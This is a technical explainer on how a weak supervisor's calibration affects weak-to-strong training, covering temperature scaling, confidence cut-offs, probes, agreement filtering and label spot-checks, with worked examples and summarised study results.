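Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 items in a two-class task, and its logits are all twice as large as they should be. A temperature of 2 would calibrate the supervisor.

| Items | Accuracy | Confidence before scaling | Confidence after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 98% | 0.9996 | 0.98 |
| 300 | 90% | 0.988 | 0.90 |
| 200 | 82% | 0.954 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 60% | 0.692 | 0.60 |

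In total, 114 of the labels are wrong. The next table compares five uses of the probabilities before and after scaling.

| Use | Measure | Before scaling | After scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft targets | ECE of a student that matches them | 7.0% | 0% |
| Cut-off at 0.95 | Labels kept | 900 | 400 |
| | Share of kept labels that are wrong | 8.2% | 2.0% |
| Loss weights | Share of training weight on wrong labels | 9.4% | 8.1% |
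| Estimate of label noise | Estimated share of wrong labels | 4.4% | 11.4% |
| Keeping the top 400 | Share of kept labels that are wrong | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Soft targets are the supervisor's probabilities used in place of true labels. A student that fits them perfectly is as overconfident as its supervisor. Inflated targets also make it harder for the student to predict a different class from the supervisor, because the gradient on the student's logit equals the difference between the target and the student's probability. If the student gives the supervisor's class a probability of 0.3, overconfidence enlarges this difference by 3% for the 400 most reliable labels but by 31% for the 100 least reliable.

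A fixed cut-off of 0.95 should keep only labels that have at least a 95% chance of being right. If the supervisor's logits are twice as large as they should be, the cut-off keeps any label with a chance above 81%. The student then gets more than twice as many labels, but the share that are wrong is about four times as high.

Loss weights make uncertain labels count less in training. The table uses a weight of $2c - 1$ for confidence $c$, so a label with confidence 0.5 gets no weight. Without weights, wrong labels make up 11.4% of the training signal. Weights based on calibrated confidences reduce this to 8.1%, and weights based on overconfident ones reduce it only to 9.4%.

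Averaging $1 - c$ over all labels estimates the fraction of labels that are wrong. For the overconfident supervisor, this gives about 44 wrong labels, but there are actually 114. That is 2.6 times as many, the same ratio as for Chen and colleagues' T5 on MNLI.

In a two-class task, temperature scaling doesn't change the ranking of the labels, so the 400 highest-ranked labels are the same before and after scaling. The ranking doesn't show how many of those 400 are wrong, so estimating that number still requires checking some of them.

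### Two ways to rely less on calibration

A change to the student's loss can reduce the effect of overconfident soft targets. Burns and colleagues mixed the supervisor's probability $f_w$ with the student's own prediction $\hat{f}$, rounded to 0 or 1:

$$\text{target} = (1 - \alpha) f_w + \alpha \hat{f}$$

For the largest students, $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 0.75 during the first fifth of training. At $\alpha = 0.75$, if the student predicts the first class and the supervisor gives that class a probability of 0.10, the target is 0.775. If the supervisor is overconfident and gives 0.01 instead, the target is nearly the same, at 0.7525. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. However, it trains the student to be confident in its own predictions, so the student's probabilities may need recalibrating afterwards.

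A labelled sample can also replace calibration in choosing a cut-off. Uzunoğlu and colleagues tried many cut-offs on such a sample and measured the share of wrong labels $\hat r$ among the $n$ labels that each one kept. They accepted a cut-off if

$$\hat r + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} \leq 0.1$$

The square root allows for sampling error, and $\delta$, here 0.1, is the accepted risk that the true share of wrong labels exceeds the left-hand side. With 3,000 labelled chess puzzles, the chosen cut-off kept about 474. This made the allowance 4.9 percentage points, so the cut-off was acceptable only if at most about 5% of those 474 labels were wrong. On new puzzles, the cut-off kept 16%, and fewer than 10% of the kept labels were wrong.

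The guarantee applies only to a cut-off chosen in advance. None of the 3,000 cut-offs passed after a correction for trying so many. Uzunoğlu and colleagues suggest trying fewer cut-offs, or choosing the cut-off on one part of the sample and checking it on another.

### Why a supervisor should not label its own training examples

Burns and colleagues had the supervisor label only the half of the data it had not trained on. This matters because a classifier's high confidence on its training examples is usually justified, but that is weak evidence that its confidence on new inputs is justified too.

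Suppose a pool contains 500 training examples and 500 new ones, and the supervisor gives them all a confidence of about 0.99. It labels every training example correctly but only 90% of the new ones. Its accuracy across the pool is 95%, so it looks less overconfident than it is on new inputs. If it is even slightly more confident on every training example than on any new one, the 500 highest-ranked labels will all be for examples that already had true labels, and the student will learn nothing new from them.

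Having a supervisor label its own training examples doesn't help find mistakes in the original labels, because a supervisor that has trained long enough to memorize a wrong label will repeat it with high confidence.

Cross-fitting avoids both problems when someone needs probabilities for every labelled example. It divides the examples into, say, five parts and fine-tunes five supervisors, each on four of the parts. Each supervisor predicts probabilities for the part it didn't train on. The supervisors' logits may differ in scale, so each supervisor may need its own temperature.

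The examples used to fit a temperature must also be kept out of the supervisor's fine-tuning data, so the supervisor needs one set of true labels for fine-tuning and another for recalibration before it labels anything.

### How much calibration error the student inherits

A student trained on soft targets might be expected to end up about as well calibrated as its supervisor. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derived a bound on the difference. With two classes, it is

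$$\bigl| \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{student}} - \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{supervisor}} \bigr| \leq \sqrt{1 - e^{-d}}$$

Here $d$ is the average divergence between the two models' probabilities, which is the extra cross-entropy from the student not matching its targets exactly. If the student matches them exactly, $d$ is zero and the ECEs are equal.

The bound is too loose to be much use in practice. A divergence of 0.01 allows the ECEs to differ by about 0.10, which is larger than many of the calibration errors of fine-tuned classifiers. A student that gives 0.85 wherever its supervisor gives 0.90 already has a divergence of about 0.011. To guarantee that the ECEs differ by no more than 0.01, the divergence would have to be about 0.0001.

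The bound also fails for some pairs of models. Suppose the two classes are equally common and the supervisor gives each a probability of 0.50 on every input. The supervisor cannot tell the classes apart, but it is perfectly calibrated. Suppose the student gives the true class a probability of 0.51 on every input. The divergence between the two models is only 0.0002, so the bound allows the student an ECE of at most 0.014. But the student is always right with a confidence of 0.51, so its ECE is 0.49.

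ECE can jump like this because a tiny change in the probabilities can separate inputs that previously shared the same one. Błasiok and colleagues' smooth calibration error does not jump this way, and it satisfies a bound of the same form with twice the allowance. The example is extreme, but a milder version can occur in practice. A student that corrects many of its supervisor's mistakes while copying its probabilities will be less overconfident than the supervisor, and may even be underconfident.

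Yao and colleagues also tested four sizes of GPT-2 and four of Pythia, another family of language models. The models had to predict which of two replies to a prompt people preferred as less harmful. The researchers fine-tuned the supervisors on 4,000 examples, had them label another 4,000, and used the rest for testing. After fine-tuning on true labels, the smallest Pythia model had an accuracy of 92.45% and an ECE of 4.9%, and the smallest GPT-2 had 90.95% and 4.2%. These ECEs are about 65% and 46% of the models' error rates.

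Larger students tended to have higher ECEs. As the supervisor grew, the student's ECE first fell and then rose. Yao and colleagues suggest a trade-off between the supervisor's calibration and its disagreement with the student. The bound is compatible with this pattern but doesn't imply it.

Training the larger students for more epochs lowered both their accuracy and their ECE, bringing them closer to the smallest model, which supervised them. Long training usually raises ECE. Soft targets favour a finite margin, as label smoothing does, so long training pulls the student towards the supervisor's probabilities instead of towards 1. ECE fell, but the largest GPT-2 eventually became less accurate than its supervisor. Burns and colleagues also found that students much larger than their supervisors could start losing accuracy before finishing one epoch.

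### Selecting labels by confidence or with a probe

Uzunoğlu and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which labels to keep, using five sets of multiple-choice questions. Their supervisors were pretrained models, prompted with the questions but not fine-tuned. Every method kept the same number of labels, so the results differ only because the methods chose different labels.

One method kept the labels with the highest confidence. Another gave the supervisor five worked examples in the prompt before measuring its confidence. A third used a probe, a small network that scores labels from the supervisor's internal activations.

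The table gives results for a supervisor with 1 billion parameters, OLMo2-1B, and a student with 13 billion. Recovery here is the student's accuracy gain from training on the selected labels, as a share of its gain from training on true labels. Unlike PGR, it measures gains from the student's own accuracy before training.

| Selection method | Recovery, all five sets | Recovery without OpenBookQA |
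|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.2% | 70% |
| Confidence | 17.6% | 73% |
| Confidence after five worked examples | 55.4% | 83% |
| Probe | 95.9% | 99% |

Selecting labels by confidence was barely better than selecting them at random. The student's average accuracy was 75.1% with the most confident labels and 74.7% with randomly selected ones. The results were similar when a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model supervised students of up to 14 billion parameters.

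The probe's advantage comes mostly from OpenBookQA, a set of science questions on which the supervisor was right only a third of the time. Training on randomly chosen labels lowered the student's accuracy there from 65.4% to 54.2%, and training on the most confident labels lowered it to 55.4%. Training on the labels the probe chose raised it to 78.8%. On the other four sets, even randomly chosen labels gave most of the possible improvement.

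The probe separated right from wrong answers on OpenBookQA with an AUROC of 1.00, which is surprisingly good for such a weak supervisor. Overlap between the probe's training questions and this test set could explain it. The probe's AUROC was 0.78 on another set of science questions and 0.69 on questions about social situations, which may be better guides to how a probe would do elsewhere. On those two sets together, recovery was about 74% with random labels, 80% with the most confident labels and 97% with the probe.

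The probe also needs labelled data to learn which of the supervisor's answers are right. On chess puzzles, its AUROC was 0.76 with 100 labelled examples, 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. The labels can come from a different dataset, but the task must have the same format. A probe trained on chess had an AUROC of only 0.56 on multiple-choice questions.

We can infer little from these results about the confidence of a fine-tuned classifier, because the probe had learned the multiple-choice task from labelled examples and the supervisors had not. A fairer comparison would fine-tune the supervisor on the labels used to train the probe, then select by the supervisor's confidence.

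The chess experiments come closer to this. Pretrained models rarely produced a valid move, so Uzunoğlu and colleagues briefly fine-tuned the supervisors on 10,000 puzzles. Selecting by confidence then beat random selection in seven of eight pairs of supervisor and student. In one pair, which had a four-billion-parameter student, it raised accuracy from 27.0% to 36.9%, slightly more than the probe's 35.4%. The probe did better than confidence in the other seven pairs.

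### Filtering by agreement

Other researchers have filtered labels by how consistently the supervisor answers. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, Guo and Yang (2024) fine-tuned supervisors of about seven billion parameters on true labels. They then asked the supervisors each new question several times, reordering the answer options or rewording the question, and kept the half on which the answers varied least.

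Whether a supervisor gives the same answer when the options are reordered depends less on the scale of the logits than its confidence does. A supervisor might give 0.99 to one answer and then 0.99 to a different one after the options change places. Its confidence would be high both times, but the disagreement would show that this confidence is unreliable.

With equal amounts of training data, filtering raised the student's accuracy in 14 of 16 comparisons, with one tie. The largest gains, between 8 and 20 points, were on questions about everyday ethics, where unfiltered labels had made every student less accurate than its supervisor. All but one of the other gains were below 2.5 points.

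Some of the benefit may have come from the varied questions themselves, because the students in the unfiltered comparison saw each question in only one form. But when Guo and Yang used the varied questions and weighted the answers by agreement instead of filtering, the gains on the ethics questions were only 2 to 10 points. This suggests removing uncertain labels also helped.

In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters to supervise a 70-billion-parameter student on school mathematics problems. The supervisor wrote ten solutions to each problem, and the researchers kept only the problems on which enough solutions reached the same answer. This filtering raised the student's performance gap recovered (PGR) from 7% to 99%.

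The improvement looks enormous partly because the supervisor was already close to the ceiling, so each point of accuracy added about 18 points of PGR. The student's accuracy rose from 75.2% to 80.3%. With 1,319 test problems, chance alone could easily shift the PGR by 20 points.

Shi and colleagues found that filtering too strictly made students worse, even though more of the remaining labels were right. On a harder set of mathematics problems, rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty, strict filtering lowered the average difficulty of the remaining problems from 3.48 to 2.66 and the share on counting and probability from 10.8% to 4.3%. To fix this, they had the newly trained student answer the discarded problems, kept its most consistent answers, and trained the original large model again on both sets. Its accuracy rose to 81.5%.

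Burns and colleagues had little success with filtering. They kept only the most confident 5% to 20% of labels in each class, which helped when about 60% of the labels were right but stopped helping at around 70% to 80%, even though the supervisors' probabilities were typically well calibrated. This may be because, when most labels are right, removing the errors doesn't make up for losing most of the data, especially the difficult examples.

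Easy examples don't always hurt the student, however. In the chess experiments, the probe tended to select easier puzzles. To test the effect of difficulty alone, Uzunoğlu and colleagues chose labels at random but matched the probe's mix of difficulty. Compared with ordinary random selection, this raised accuracy from 27.0% to 29.7% for the 4-billion-parameter student but lowered it from 38.1% to 35.9% for the 14-billion-parameter student.

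### Whether the new data resembles the old

Whether a small supervisor's probabilities can be trusted depends mainly on how closely the data it will label resembles the data used to fine-tune and recalibrate it. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, the supervisors were fine-tuned on one half of a dataset and labeled the other half, and they trained for only two epochs. Desai and Durrett found good calibration under similar conditions, but their BERT and RoBERTa models had much higher ECEs on out-of-domain data.

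The evidence on selecting labels supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Confidence was more useful on chess, where the supervisors had trained on similar puzzles, than on the multiple-choice questions, for which they had no training. But the two tasks also differ in other ways. Shi and colleagues also showed that filtering can work without fine-tuning on the task, at least when the supervisor reasons through each problem several times.

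Unfamiliar data can undermine even the uses that don't need calibration. Suppose the supervisor in the example labels messages from a new source, and its 400 most confident labels are right 85% of the time instead of 98%. Keeping those labels would give the student 60 wrong ones instead of 8. Their confidence after scaling would still be 0.98, so the change would not be visible in the supervisor's output. A new temperature could correct the confidence but would not remove any of the 60 mistakes.

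The simplest check is to have people verify a random sample of the labels that the student will train on. If all 59 labels in a sample are correct, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the whole set are wrong. When the data comes from several sources, each source needs its own sample, because good labels from a large source can hide bad ones from a small source. A sample used to fit a new temperature should come from the whole pool, not just from the most confident labels.

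This check requires people who can recognize a right answer. Burns and colleagues studied weak supervisors because future models may work on problems that people can't judge reliably. In that case, the supervisor would have to be trained and recalibrated on easier problems, and nobody could directly check whether its probabilities were still accurate on the harder ones.
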